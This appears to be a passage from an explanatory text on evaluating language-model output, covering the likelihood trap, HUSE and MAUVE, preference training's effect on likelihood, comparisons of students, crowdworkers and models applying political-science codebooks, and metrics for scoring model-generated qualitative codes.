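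In models built for practical use, unlike these, likelihood and quality often improve together. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compared four sizes of GPT-2. From the smallest to the largest, a smoothed version of perplexity fell from 25.9 to 13.7, and crowdworkers' preference for the text rose at every step. But with a different method of sampling words, workers preferred the smallest model's text to that of the next size up.

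### The likelihood trap

Held-out likelihood is computed on text that people wrote. Developers have also used the probability a model assigns to its own output, assuming that its most probable texts are its best. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption across the whole range of probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a text and generated 100 continuations of equal length, from very improbable to very probable. Crowdworkers rated each on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality", and the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of five continuations with similar probabilities. The averages rose with probability up to a point and then fell, a pattern the researchers named the likelihood trap. The 2020 preprint of their paper puts the turning point at a log probability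 of −58.09, which is a perplexity of about 7 for a continuation of 30 tokens.

Three continuations of a passage about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, show what lies on either side (the perplexities assume 30 tokens):

| Continuation | Log probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected phrases about an apology and a blog | −177 | 365 |
| A comparison with the 2010 team, then a remark about a player | −74 | 12 |
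| A few words about the team's division, then the opening again | −14 | 1.6 |

Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's ordinary samples were more probable than the turning point. Picking words at random according to the model's probabilities therefore rarely produces such text, but searching for the most probable text favors it.

Probability can be a poor guide to quality even when a sampler avoids the likelihood trap. Zhang and colleagues built a sampler that favoured probable continuations but rejected any above the likelihood at which quality starts to fall. Workers rated its output below that of every other method in the comparison. One likely reason is that a single cutoff does not suit every opening. It removed almost no samples for some openings and nearly half for others.

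Continuations with the same probability can also differ in quality. The researchers paired samples of equal probability, one drawn from the unmodified model and one drawn at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words more likely at each step. Workers clearly preferred the samples drawn at 0.7.

### Why the most probable text repeats itself

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured what happens at the high end without asking anyone for a rating. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens, using several methods of choosing words:

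- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word.
- Beam search extends several of the most probable partial texts at once and keeps the best.
- Pure sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable words.
- Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%.

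They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

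GPT-2 assigned far lower probability to human writing than to the output of greedy decoding or beam search. A more thorough search would not close this gap, because it would only find even more probable text.

Each time a phrase recurs, a language model becomes more likely to repeat it again. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random strings of words. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) report in *Mirostat* a nearly linear relation between repetition and the logarithm of perplexity. When a sampler allowed only a few likely words, perplexity fell as the text grew longer and the text became repetitive, whereas allowing many words made perplexity rise and the text become incoherent.

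Even without this feedback, the most probable sequence need not resemble ordinary ones. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But so many sequences mix heads and tails that nobody would expect to see 100 heads. For language, Holtzman and his co-authors suggest a further reason: people avoid stating the obvious.

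### HUSE: ratings combined with probabilities

A rater who judges one text at a time cannot tell whether a model writes the same thing every time. "I don't know" is a reasonable reply to many questions, but a chatbot that always gives it is useless. Sampling methods that improve the average text usually reduce variety, so researchers looked for measures of both quality and variety. Two of these, HUSE and MAUVE, date from the time of GPT-2 and are now mainly of historical interest.

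Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, proposed HUSE. It measures how hard it is to tell a model's sentences from human ones, using two numbers for each sentence:

- the log probability that the model gives to the sentence, divided by its length
- the average of 20 crowdworkers' ratings of how typical the sentence is

A simple classifier predicts the source of each sentence from the 16 sentences with the most similar pairs of numbers. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it ranges from 0, when the classifier is always right, to 1, when it does no better than chance and is wrong half the time.

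The model that repeats one sentence would score close to 0. Raters might find its sentence as typical as the human ones, but the probabilities would still distinguish them, because the model assigns a probability of 1 to its own sentence and 0 to the human sentences.

The researchers obtain a quality score, HUSE-Q, by running the classifier on the ratings alone. The diversity score is 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q, so it falls when the probabilities make the classifier more accurate. They applied all three to models that write news headlines and replies to Reddit comments:

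| Task and temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines, 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Replies, 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Replies, 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Judged by ratings alone, both models would have seemed much better at the lower temperature. But at that temperature, the headline model gave a very low probability to a journalist's headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", which workers found just as typical as the model's own.

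HUSE needs the model's probabilities, and it fails when a sampler excludes words. Holtzman and colleagues got scores near zero for top-k and nucleus sampling, although people liked the text. They got usable scores only after mixing some of the model's original probabilities back in.

### MAUVE: two collections of text compared

MAUVE compares model text with human text without using raters or the model's probabilities. Pillutla and colleagues start with a few thousand human texts and as many from the model. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and a clustering program sorts the texts into 500 groups. The researchers then compare P, the share of human texts in each group, with Q, the share of model texts in each group.

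The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ:

KL(P | R) = Σ P × ln(P / R)

The KL divergence between P and Q is infinite if one of them has texts in a group where the other has none. The researchers therefore compare each with a blend of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. For every λ between 0 and 1, they plot the point

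(exp(−5 × KL(Q | R)), exp(−5 × KL(P | R)))

MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. The first coordinate drops when the model generates text that people do not write, and the second drops when it fails to generate text that people do write.

Suppose there are only two groups, with human texts split evenly between them and all of the model's texts in one. An equal blend of the two distributions, R, has shares of 75% and 25%. KL(Q | R) is then 0.29 and KL(P | R) is 0.14, so the point is (0.24, 0.49). Two identical collections would give (1, 1) and a MAUVE of 1.

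For web text generated by GPT-2, greedy decoding had a MAUVE score of 0.02, pure sampling 0.88 and nucleus sampling 0.94. Researchers also made deliberately bad text by choosing the first 15% of tokens at random and the rest to bring perplexity close to that of human writing. This text matched human perplexity almost exactly, but its MAUVE score was only 0.06.

MAUVE scores a whole collection of texts, so it can't show which of two stories is better. It also rewards resemblance to human writing, including the faults in that writing, so a model that wrote better than the people in the comparison would score lower for it.

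### Which findings depend on crowd ratings

Much of the case against likelihood relies on crowdworkers' ratings, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Zhang and colleagues screened 550 workers and admitted about a quarter, but the kappa for those workers' judgments of which of two continuations was better was only about 0.20. When the team gave the same tasks to separate groups at midnight and at noon, the groups' ratings put the sampling methods in a consistent order. The averages were repeatable, but both groups could share a bias.

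The exact turning point of the likelihood trap and the ranking of sampling methods by quality are therefore both uncertain. The turning point is especially uncertain because the curve comes from only 100 sentences. HUSE uses human ratings directly. MAUVE does not, but the evidence that it tracks quality comes largely from 214 Mechanical Turk workers. Across eight combinations of model and sampling method, its rank correlation with their judgments was 0.95 for how human-like the text was and 0.81 for how interesting it was.

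The noise argument and the finding that a search for probable text produces loops don't depend on human raters. The first is arithmetic, and a program can count the loops. Calling an article bad because it ends in a loop does require human judgement, but few people would dispute that judgement.

### Models trained on human preferences

GPT-2 learned only to predict text, while developers also train current chatbots on human preferences. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, took outputs from a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained this way and compared each one's probability under the original model with its score from a reward model. Across 50,000 texts, more probable ones tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.38). But across large collections of texts sampled in different ways, those with a higher average log probability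 tended to have a lower average score (a correlation of −0.93).

Both can be true. In theory, preference training gives a text x a new probability proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)/β), where p is the original model, r the reward and β a constant. The new log probability is therefore

ln p(x) + r(x)/β + a constant

In a large sample from the trained model, the average of this sum hardly varies, so a collection with a higher average for one part must have a lower average for the other. This negative correlation results from how the collections are produced, so it is not evidence that readers prefer improbable text. Quality here means the reward model's score, not anyone's opinion.

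Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trained two chatbots, from the Qwen and Llama families, on answers people had written on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Compared with weighting all answers equally, giving more weight to the ones people preferred made the models fit new preferences better but assign lower likelihood to new human answers.

A small example shows why. Suppose people give two answers to a question equally often. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 over the answers. If training moves the probabilities to 0.88 for the preferred answer and 0.12 for the other, perplexity rises to about 3.1. Favouring the other answer by the same amount has the same effect. In line with this, likelihood also fell when the researchers favoured unpopular answers, and in all forty runs in which they shuffled the weights at random.

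Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also improved the fit to preferences and lowered the likelihood of human answers in every setting. So a developer who chose between chatbots by their perplexity on human answers could reject the one people prefer.

The researchers also scored answers by how much more probable they were under a model fitted to human writing than under the original chatbot. The score identified the human answer in a human-chatbot pair almost every time. But it only weakly predicted which of two answers people preferred, and among answers of similar length its predictions were at or below chance. These results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether the results hold for larger training pipelines.

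The loss of variety persists in newer models. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 language models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and found that words which could lead to a good text often ranked below words which could not. Any rule that keeps only the top-ranked words must then drop some good options or admit bad ones. The losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a rule keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 30 steps, only about 4% of the good texts can still be generated. Larger models in the study did not reliably do better.

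The team used an LLM judge to decide which open-ended text was good. They also used tasks for which a program can list every valid answer, such as naming a random US state. On that task, one Llama model gave every valid answer a higher probability than any invalid one, but the probabilities were so uneven that the usual sampling methods could not produce the full range of states without errors.

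## The same codebook applied by students, crowdworkers and models

Researchers usually address vague criteria with a written codebook, and they can give the same one to people and language models. Nakamura and colleagues did this with tasks from 14 published political science studies. They picked one concept from each study, such as negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts at random from the study's collection. Three doctoral students and 13 language models decided whether each text was an example of the concept, and 165 crowdworkers did the same for some of the texts.

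Most of the original studies had not published a codebook, so the researchers wrote new ones from the articles. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, drafted them, and the researchers checked every part. The definitions and rules were very short. In a study of village meetings in India, for example, a speech counted as "fund allocation" if the speaker mentioned allocating, approving, spending or reporting public funds. A speech about a government scheme counted only if the speaker discussed funding or amounts. One villager complained that the council had approved payments for 13 people but only two had received them. The students disagreed on how to code this speech.

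The students were the paper's three authors. They worked separately, without training or discussion, because the models would not have had any understanding the students reached together.

### How far the students agreed

The students' alpha ranged from 0.87 to −0.02. These are eight of the 14 tasks:

| Concept | Alpha | Average agreement between two students |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 98.7% |
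| Taxes as a cost of climate action | 0.75 | 93.3% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88.0% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 84.7% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72.0% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90.0% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64.0% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53.3% |

The students agreed more often about commercial issues than about gun control, but their alpha was lower for commercial issues because few of the texts were about them.

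When labeling emotive rhetoric, any two students agreed about half the time, as they would have by tossing coins. In one contested speech, a British minister told a colleague that her constituents should be proud of her. The codebook's criterion was language that elicits an emotional response, which left unclear whether routine parliamentary praise counts.

### Models and crowdworkers compared with the students

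Nakamura and colleagues divided the tasks into the seven with the highest alphas and the seven with the lowest. Mistral 7B, the oldest model, did clearly worse than the others. The other 12 had these average alphas with the students:

| | Seven easier tasks | Seven harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Students with one another | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with students | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

On the harder tasks, all 12 models agreed with the students at least as well as the students agreed with one another. This may be because each student had personal habits in applying the codebook. When two students are compared, both sets of habits affect their agreement, but when a student is compared with a model that sticks to a common reading, only the student's habits do. In line with this, the models' average alpha rose by 0.08 when the researchers compared them with the students' majority vote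 instead of with individual students.

Each crowdworker coded 20 texts from one study, ten on which the models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. On these texts, the average alpha with the students was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowdworkers. The models were closer to the students in 11 of the 14 studies. The crowdworkers were native English speakers who had passed attention checks. Within a given task, workers with more education or political knowledge did not reliably agree more with the students.

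### Texts that divide everyone

The students split on 395 of the 1,400 texts, and the models tended to disagree about the same ones. The researchers measured disagreement among the models as

2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that answered "yes". The result is zero if all 13 models agree, 0.14 if one dissents and 0.26 if two do. On the easier tasks, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they split. On the harder tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

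A second test shows that random mistakes by the students cannot explain this pattern. The researchers called a text clear if two of the students agreed about it and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared the models with the third student. On the easier tasks, the models and the third student agreed on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. On the harder tasks, they agreed on 81% and 65%. If the first two students had disagreed only because of random mistakes, the models and the third student should have agreed about as often on ambiguous texts as on clear ones.

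Subject specialists had the same difficulty as the students. Five specialists with doctorates coded texts from two of the studies. They agreed with one another on 93% of the texts where the models agreed most, but on only 60% of those where the models agreed least. The students' percentages were the same.

However, a text can be difficult without being ambiguous. The researchers tested whether six text features, such as rare words or negation, predicted disagreement. Only length clearly did for the students, and its effect was not statistically significant for the models. Some long passages may have had a correct label that students missed because they overlooked a detail.

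Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among several models to choose which texts people should review. Disagreement between repeated runs of one model is a less reliable guide. Over ten runs with some randomness, GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts the students disagreed on and 11% of the others. Gemma 3-27B did so on only 2% and 1%, so a model can answer consistently on a text that careful readers dispute.

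### A codebook with four added examples

If vague rules cause disagreement, better rules should reduce it. The researchers tested this on a study of the advice that US presidents received in Cold War crises. Coders decided whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics and resolve or about military matters. One contested note described a country's rebels as not all alike and hard to talk to while American troops were there.

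With a revised codebook, the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the newer models also agreed with the students more than before, several with alphas between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the smallest models, did worse, perhaps because they could not handle the longer instructions.

In the versions printed in the paper's appendix, the revision mainly adds four sample passages, two political and two military. The definition and rules are essentially unchanged, although the paper describes the revision as clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving coders examples than for rewording rules.

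The same students coded the same texts twice, and one of the authors had written the revision, so practice or memory may explain part of their improvement. The crowdworkers provide a cleaner test because the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one version of the codebook. Ten workers coded 20 texts with the original, and 12 coded the same texts with the revision. Alpha among the workers was 0.05 with the original and 0.36 with the revision. Workers using the revision also agreed more with the students, at 66% compared with 60%, but that difference could be due to chance.

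With the revised codebook, the students disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with one another, so it seems unlikely that they agreed more only because they had learned the same wrong rule.

### Bounds for texts that remain ambiguous

Some texts will stay ambiguous under any usable codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose that researchers report a range that covers every defensible way of labelling them. Suppose a researcher wants to know the share θ of N texts that deserve a "yes". If Yᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", then

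θ = (1/N) × (Σ Yᵢ over clear texts + Σ Yᵢ over ambiguous texts)

The ambiguous texts have no single correct Yᵢ, but each must count as either 0 or 1. The second sum therefore lies between zero and the number of ambiguous texts, which gives

clear "yes" texts / N ≤ θ ≤ (clear "yes" texts + ambiguous texts) / N

If 300 of 1,000 texts are clearly "yes", 600 are clearly "no" and 100 are ambiguous, the share of "yes" texts lies between 30% and 40%. A researcher who coded every ambiguous text as "no" would report 30%, with no sign that other reasonable readings could raise the figure by up to ten points.

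For a large collection, nobody can review every text for ambiguity. Researchers can instead flag the texts on which models disagree, then correct the total by reviewing a random sample. Suppose the models' disagreement flags 80 of the 1,000 texts. The researcher reviews 200 at random and judges 20 of them ambiguous, while the flags had picked out only 16 of the 200. The sample is a fifth of the collection, so the estimated number of ambiguous texts is

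80 + (20 − 16) / 0.2 = 100

Flagging too many texts as ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary, but missing ambiguous ones can make it too narrow. The researchers therefore advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative label cannot be ruled out.

The method also works for regressions. The researcher gives each ambiguous text whichever label lowers the estimated effect, then recalculates it with whichever label raises it. Nakamura and colleagues applied this to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue in United Nations speeches. They judged 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous. One called climate change a grave threat to human survival but did not suggest that it was a matter for the Security Council, which was also a requirement of the original study's definition. Different defensible labels for such passages could reverse the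 sign of an estimated effect. Two conventional methods that gave every passage a single label produced much more precise estimates.

The bounds assume that the labels on clear texts are correct. If 50 of the 300 clear "yes" texts should have been "no", the true range is 25% to 35%, but the researcher would still report 30% to 40%. An extension of the method corrects mistakes that people find in the reviewed sample, but it cannot correct a mistake that the reviewers share.

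### When coders agree on the wrong concept

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little empirical reason to prefer attentive human coders over models on quality alone. In their results, recent models' codes agree with human codes about as well as human codes agree with one another. This agreement doesn't show that either group measures the intended concept, and an incomplete codebook can cause errors in both.

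*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four established codebooks that define "protest" differently. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political conflict, requires at least three participants and excludes events in which the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, has no minimum size and includes violent protests. Either definition may suit a particular study, but a researcher who asks only "Is this a protest?" hasn't specified which one to use.

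Suppose peaceful protests raise the opposition's vote by 2 percentage points and violent ones lower it by 6. A researcher wants to know the effect of peaceful protests, but the codebook does not mention violence, and a quarter of the events that coders label as protests are violent. The average effect of these events is

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−6) = 0

The researcher would conclude that protests make no difference, even if every coder had followed the codebook perfectly and agreed on every text.

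Halterman and Keith simulated a similar case, using 1,000 expert labels to correct the errors in a model's labels. The correction worked when the codebook was complete, but an incomplete codebook left the estimates biased no matter how accurately the model followed it, because the expert labels had the same flaw.

Halterman and Keith assume that every text has one right label once the codebook is complete, which Nakamura and colleagues deny for some texts. One test of completeness that Halterman and Keith propose is that two experts who have only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. Of the 14 political science tasks, only negative campaigning comes close. Passing this test would not be enough, since coders could agree perfectly on a definition that ignores violence. Halterman and Keith therefore also propose that specialists should agree on which aspects of the concept a codebook has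 to cover.

Even with a complete codebook, a model may rely on the everyday meaning of a category's name. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested this with a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Its "riot" category excludes clashes between students and police, which many people would call riots. The researchers shuffled the category names among the definitions. A model that followed the definitions would have used the new names without difficulty, but accuracy fell. It also fell when they replaced the names with meaningless ones such as "LABEL_1". In another comparison, a model did better with the category names alone than with both names and definitions.

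Those tests used only two small models, the newer of which came out in July 2024. Nakamura and colleagues later tried the Pakistan codebook on 100 texts with its normal names. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at alphas of 0.64 and 0.67, while the students averaged 0.46. Newer models handle this codebook much better, but the researchers did not shuffle the names, so some of the good result could come from names whose everyday meaning is close to the definition.

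The students may also have been an easy standard for the models to match. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more than three people working alone. They partly address this with two further studies that had published their codebooks and each coder's labels. The original coders' alphas were 0.45 and 0.56, and the students' were 0.51 and 0.55. GPT-5.5 agreed with the original coders nearly as well as they agreed with one another, at 0.44 and 0.54. These codebooks predate GPT-5.5, so its success in the main study is unlikely to be due entirely to having drafted that study's instructions.

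An average alpha would also not reveal errors that vary by speaker, like those in the interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts.

### Which kinds of validity researchers check

Agreement with accepted labels is only one kind of evidence that a measurement is valid. Desai and colleagues distinguish six. The table applies them to a model that codes transport interviews for "dependence on family":

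| Kind of validity | A possible check |
|---|---|
| Face | Is the share of passages with this code plausible? |
| Convergent | Do the codes match those of trained coders? |
| Hypothesis | Is the code more common among people without a car, as theory would suggest? |
| Predictive | Does the code match the lifts from relatives that speakers record in a travel diary? |
| Discriminant | Does the model wrongly apply the code to passages that only express affection for relatives? |
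| Content | Does the code cover help with money and childcare if the study's definition includes them? |

In the social science papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed, researchers checked convergent validity for 39 of the 50 tasks according to the review's text, or 38 according to its chart. Hypothesis validity was the next most common check, but far less common. For 28 of the 42 tasks with any reported validation, researchers checked only one kind of validity.

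Even the convergent checks were sometimes limited. One team had a model label headlines for four concepts but validated only the labels for the most important one. In another case, people labelled just 50 of 68,000 posts. If a code applied to 2% of the posts, a sample of that size would contain about one example of it.

The comparison of students and models is also mainly evidence of convergent validity. The test with shuffled names is closer to a discriminant check, because it can distinguish a model that measures the codebook's "riot" from one that measures the everyday concept. This test requires texts that people have already labelled, but Halterman and Keith also propose checks that need no labels. A researcher can give the model a definition copied from the codebook and ask for the category's name, or change the order of the categories and see whether the answers change. All four models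 that Halterman and Keith tested gave different answers for some texts when the order changed.

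## Scoring codes that have no answer key

Before coders can apply a codebook, someone has to invent its labels through open coding. Suppose a patient says this in an interview about a local clinic:

> The tablets went up again in January, so I cut them in half. You wait two hours and he sees you for five minutes. I do what he says, though, because he's been right before. The blood tests are the worst part. I have to look away.

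Two researchers read the passage and settle on the codes "cost", "waiting time" and "trust in doctor". A language model writes "money worries", "price of drugs", "long waits" and "fear of needles". There is no correct list of codes to score either set against.

A single sentence can support several good codes. *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software worker who says that "whenever a bug is found, people start pointing fingers at each other". A researcher who stays close to the speaker's words might write "finger-pointing when bugs are found". One who works from theory might write "absence of psychological safety", and one who advises companies might write "need for blame-free post-mortem process".

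*Position* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies that used language models for thematic analysis, in which researchers code texts and group the codes into broader themes. It found no accepted standard for evaluating the results. In about 40% of the studies, people reviewed the output, and in 27%, researchers calculated its similarity to human themes. A surgeon who had analysed patient interviews by hand told the reviewers that evaluating such work can feel like "shooting in the dark".

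### Matching a model's codes to human ones

The usual automatic approach treats the human codes as a reference list. For each of the model's codes, a program finds the human code closest in meaning and counts the two as a match if they are similar enough. Here "money worries" and "price of drugs" both match "cost", and "long waits" matches "waiting time". Lin and colleagues calculate two scores from such matches:

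recall = human codes with at least one match / all human codes = 2/3

match rate = model codes with a match / all model codes = 3/4

The second score is normally called precision, which treats an unmatched item as an error. Lin and colleagues avoid that name because an unmatched code may be a valid reading that the human coders left out. "Fear of needles" could well be such a reading, since the patient dreads the blood tests and looks away.

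However, they go too far in treating every code from the model as valid because the model worked from the interview text. If it had written "distrust of vaccines" instead of "fear of needles", the match rate would still be 3/4, even though nothing in the passage supports it. Someone has to reread the passage to tell whether the model found a code there or made it up.

The reference list is also only one of several that people might have written. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which researchers from different institutions built substantially different codebooks from the same data. Low recall may therefore mean the model missed something important, or only that its codes did not reflect one team's interests.

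### How the threshold changes the scores

To compare the meanings of two codes, a program turns each into a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity of the lists, which ranges from −1 to 1. Lin and colleagues rescale this to run from 0 to 1 and count scores of 0.7 or above as matches. They chose this threshold after inspecting pairs that scored between 0.65 and 0.75.

Suppose the rescaled similarities for the clinic codes are 0.86 for "long waits" and "waiting time", 0.78 for "money worries" and "cost", 0.74 for "price of drugs" and "cost", and 0.62 for "fear of needles" and its nearest human code, "trust in doctor".

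| Threshold | Model codes that match | Recall | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | All four | 3/3 | 4/4 |
| 0.70 | All except "fear of needles" | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 0.76 | "Long waits", "money worries" | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.80 | "Long waits" | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The codes are the same in every row. At 0.60, both scores are perfect only because "fear of needles" counts as recovering "trust in doctor".

A rescaled threshold of 0.7 is less strict than it sounds, because it corresponds to a cosine of only 0.4. Two phrases with a cosine of zero score 0.5. In *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the same program for turning text into numbers to compare a model's themes with human ones from interviews with families affected by heart conditions. "Balancing caregiving & professional responsibilities" had a cosine of 0.558 with the human theme "Partnership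 with the care team". The researchers note that the two share vocabulary but are about different things. The pair would still easily pass a threshold of 0.4, as would 18 of the 21 themes the model generated.

Repetition can also inflate the match rate. If the model added six more ways of saying "cost", its match rate would rise from 3/4 to 9/10 while recall stayed at 2/3. Lin and colleagues therefore also report code diversity, the share of codes that remain after a program removes near-duplicates. The 2025 review by Yi and colleagues instead proposes one-to-one matching, in which each human code can pair with only one model code. "Cost" would pair with "money worries", leaving "price of drugs" unmatched, and two of the four model codes would match. This removes the reward for repetition, but it wrongly counts "price of drugs" as a novelty. It could also penalise a useful distinction, because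 worrying about money is different from facing a high price.

Lin and colleagues' own results show how far these scores can diverge. They had GPT-5 code 39 interviews with software professionals, then had further copies of the model revise the codes from one of three perspectives. The figures below are for one of their two research questions:

| GPT-5's codes | Recall | Match rate | Code diversity |
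|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 70.6% | 23.6% | 25.9% |
| Revised with no perspective | 70.6% | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| Revised to stay close to the data | 88.2% | 28.2% | 18.0% |
| Revised in line with theory | 82.4% | 44.4% | 14.3% |
| Revised for practical use | 76.5% | 46.9% | 11.2% |

Which version scores best depends on the metric. The versions with the highest match rates also had the least diverse codes. Lin and colleagues attribute the better match to merging and renaming, which made the codes more abstract. A broad code is close in meaning to many human codes, so it has more chances to match one. Over three quarters of the first version's codes matched nothing in the human codebook, and the scores don't measure how many of those were worth keeping.

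### Testing a codebook on new texts

Researchers can also score a codebook without any human codes. *LOGOS* (Pi, Yang and Nguyen, 2025) describes a system that builds a codebook from one part of a collection and applies it to the rest. The model may assign up to 20 existing codes to each new text but may not invent any. The researchers then calculate five scores, each from 0 to 1.

**Reuse** is the share of codes in the codebook that the model applies at least once to the new texts. If the clinic codebook has five codes and the model uses four of them on new interviews, reuse is 0.8.

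A language model rates **fitness** and **coverage** from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescale the ratings. Fitness is how accurately the chosen codes describe a text, even if only in part, and coverage is how completely they capture what matters in it. If a patient complains of both cost and waiting, the code "cost" fits well but covers only half of the complaint.

**Parsimony**, or lack of redundancy, is based on the average similarity between codes. For n codes it is

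1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)

where the sum runs over every pair. If three codes have similarities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and parsimony is 0.7.

**Stability** compares how often each code occurs in the old texts (P) and the new ones (Q):

1 − JSD(P, Q)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint. Suppose "cost" and "waiting time" each make up half of the codes in the old interviews, but the split is three quarters to one quarter in the new ones. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is about 0.05 and stability is 0.95.

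A codebook whose only codes were "healthcare", "personal experience" and "feelings" would be useless, because the model could apply all three to almost any patient interview, old or new.

| Measure | Can vague codes raise it? |
|---|---|
| Reuse | Yes, because they apply to nearly everything |
| Stability | Yes, because they occur about equally often in any sample |
| Parsimony | Yes, if the vague codes differ from one another |
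| Fitness | Only if the judge accepts a vague description as a proper one |
| Coverage | Only if the judge accepts a broad heading as covering the details under it |

Pi and colleagues' results follow this pattern. They compared LOGOS with a single round of open coding, which produced thousands of very specific codes, and with a version of an earlier system, LLooM, that kept only general ones. These are averages over their datasets:

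| Method | Reuse | Fitness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round of open coding | 0.209 | 0.641 | 0.672 |
| LLooM, general codes only | 0.921 | 0.482 | 0.463 |
| LOGOS | 0.892 | 0.538 | 0.565 |

The judge marked the general codes down. But the researchers add the five scores with equal weight, and LLooM gained 0.71 in reuse while losing only 0.37 in fitness and coverage combined. A developer can therefore raise the total by making codes more general, even if the codes then describe the texts less well. Reuse also rose over ten rounds of LOGOS's refinement, while fitness and coverage gradually fell.

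Parsimony has a weakness too, because it barely falls when a large codebook contains many duplicates. A codebook of 100 unrelated codes with a pairwise similarity of 0.2 has a parsimony of 0.80. Replacing half of the codes with exact copies of the other half makes half of the codebook redundant but lowers parsimony to just 0.79, because only 50 of the 4,950 pairs are duplicates.

Pi and colleagues also compared LOGOS with people, using an expert codebook of 17 ways in which teams of AI agents fail. On average, LOGOS recovered 80.4% of the expert codes. A language model did the matching, and the researchers then checked it by hand. An expert code counted as recovered if any of LOGOS's 30 groups of codes matched it, so the figure is a form of recall, and unnecessary groups could not lower it.

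In a 2026 study, Yi and colleagues applied the same five measures to LOGOS on five collections, including the heart interviews. Its average reuse was 0.41, less than half of what Pi and colleagues had reported with different texts and a different language model, so scores from separate studies are hard to compare. Refinement significantly improved the total on four collections, but the researchers compared the first codebook with whichever of up to ten rounds scored best on the test texts. Some of the gain may be luck, as when a company picks the best of several Arena entries. Luck is more likely to matter here because the judge rated fitness and coverage on only five pieces of text.

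Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the best round after the fact, and that the judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the codes. They also found the generated themes more abstract than the human ones. For example, the generated theme "Parenting & family dynamics" had a cosine similarity of 0.620 with the human theme "Change in parent role as child transitions", the second-highest in the study, but only the human theme is specific enough for a clinic to act on.

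### Experts choosing between human and model codes

Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, asked four experts to compare human codes with a model's codes. Two researchers had already coded 15 interviews about the well-being of software engineers. For 24 segments of these interviews, the experts saw both sets of codes, without knowing which was which, and chose the set that better captured the meaning and addressed the research question.

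When an interviewer asked how the company promoted diversity, one engineer answered, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder labeled this answer "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other labeled it "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". The first label names a topic, while the second also includes the engineer's view of it.

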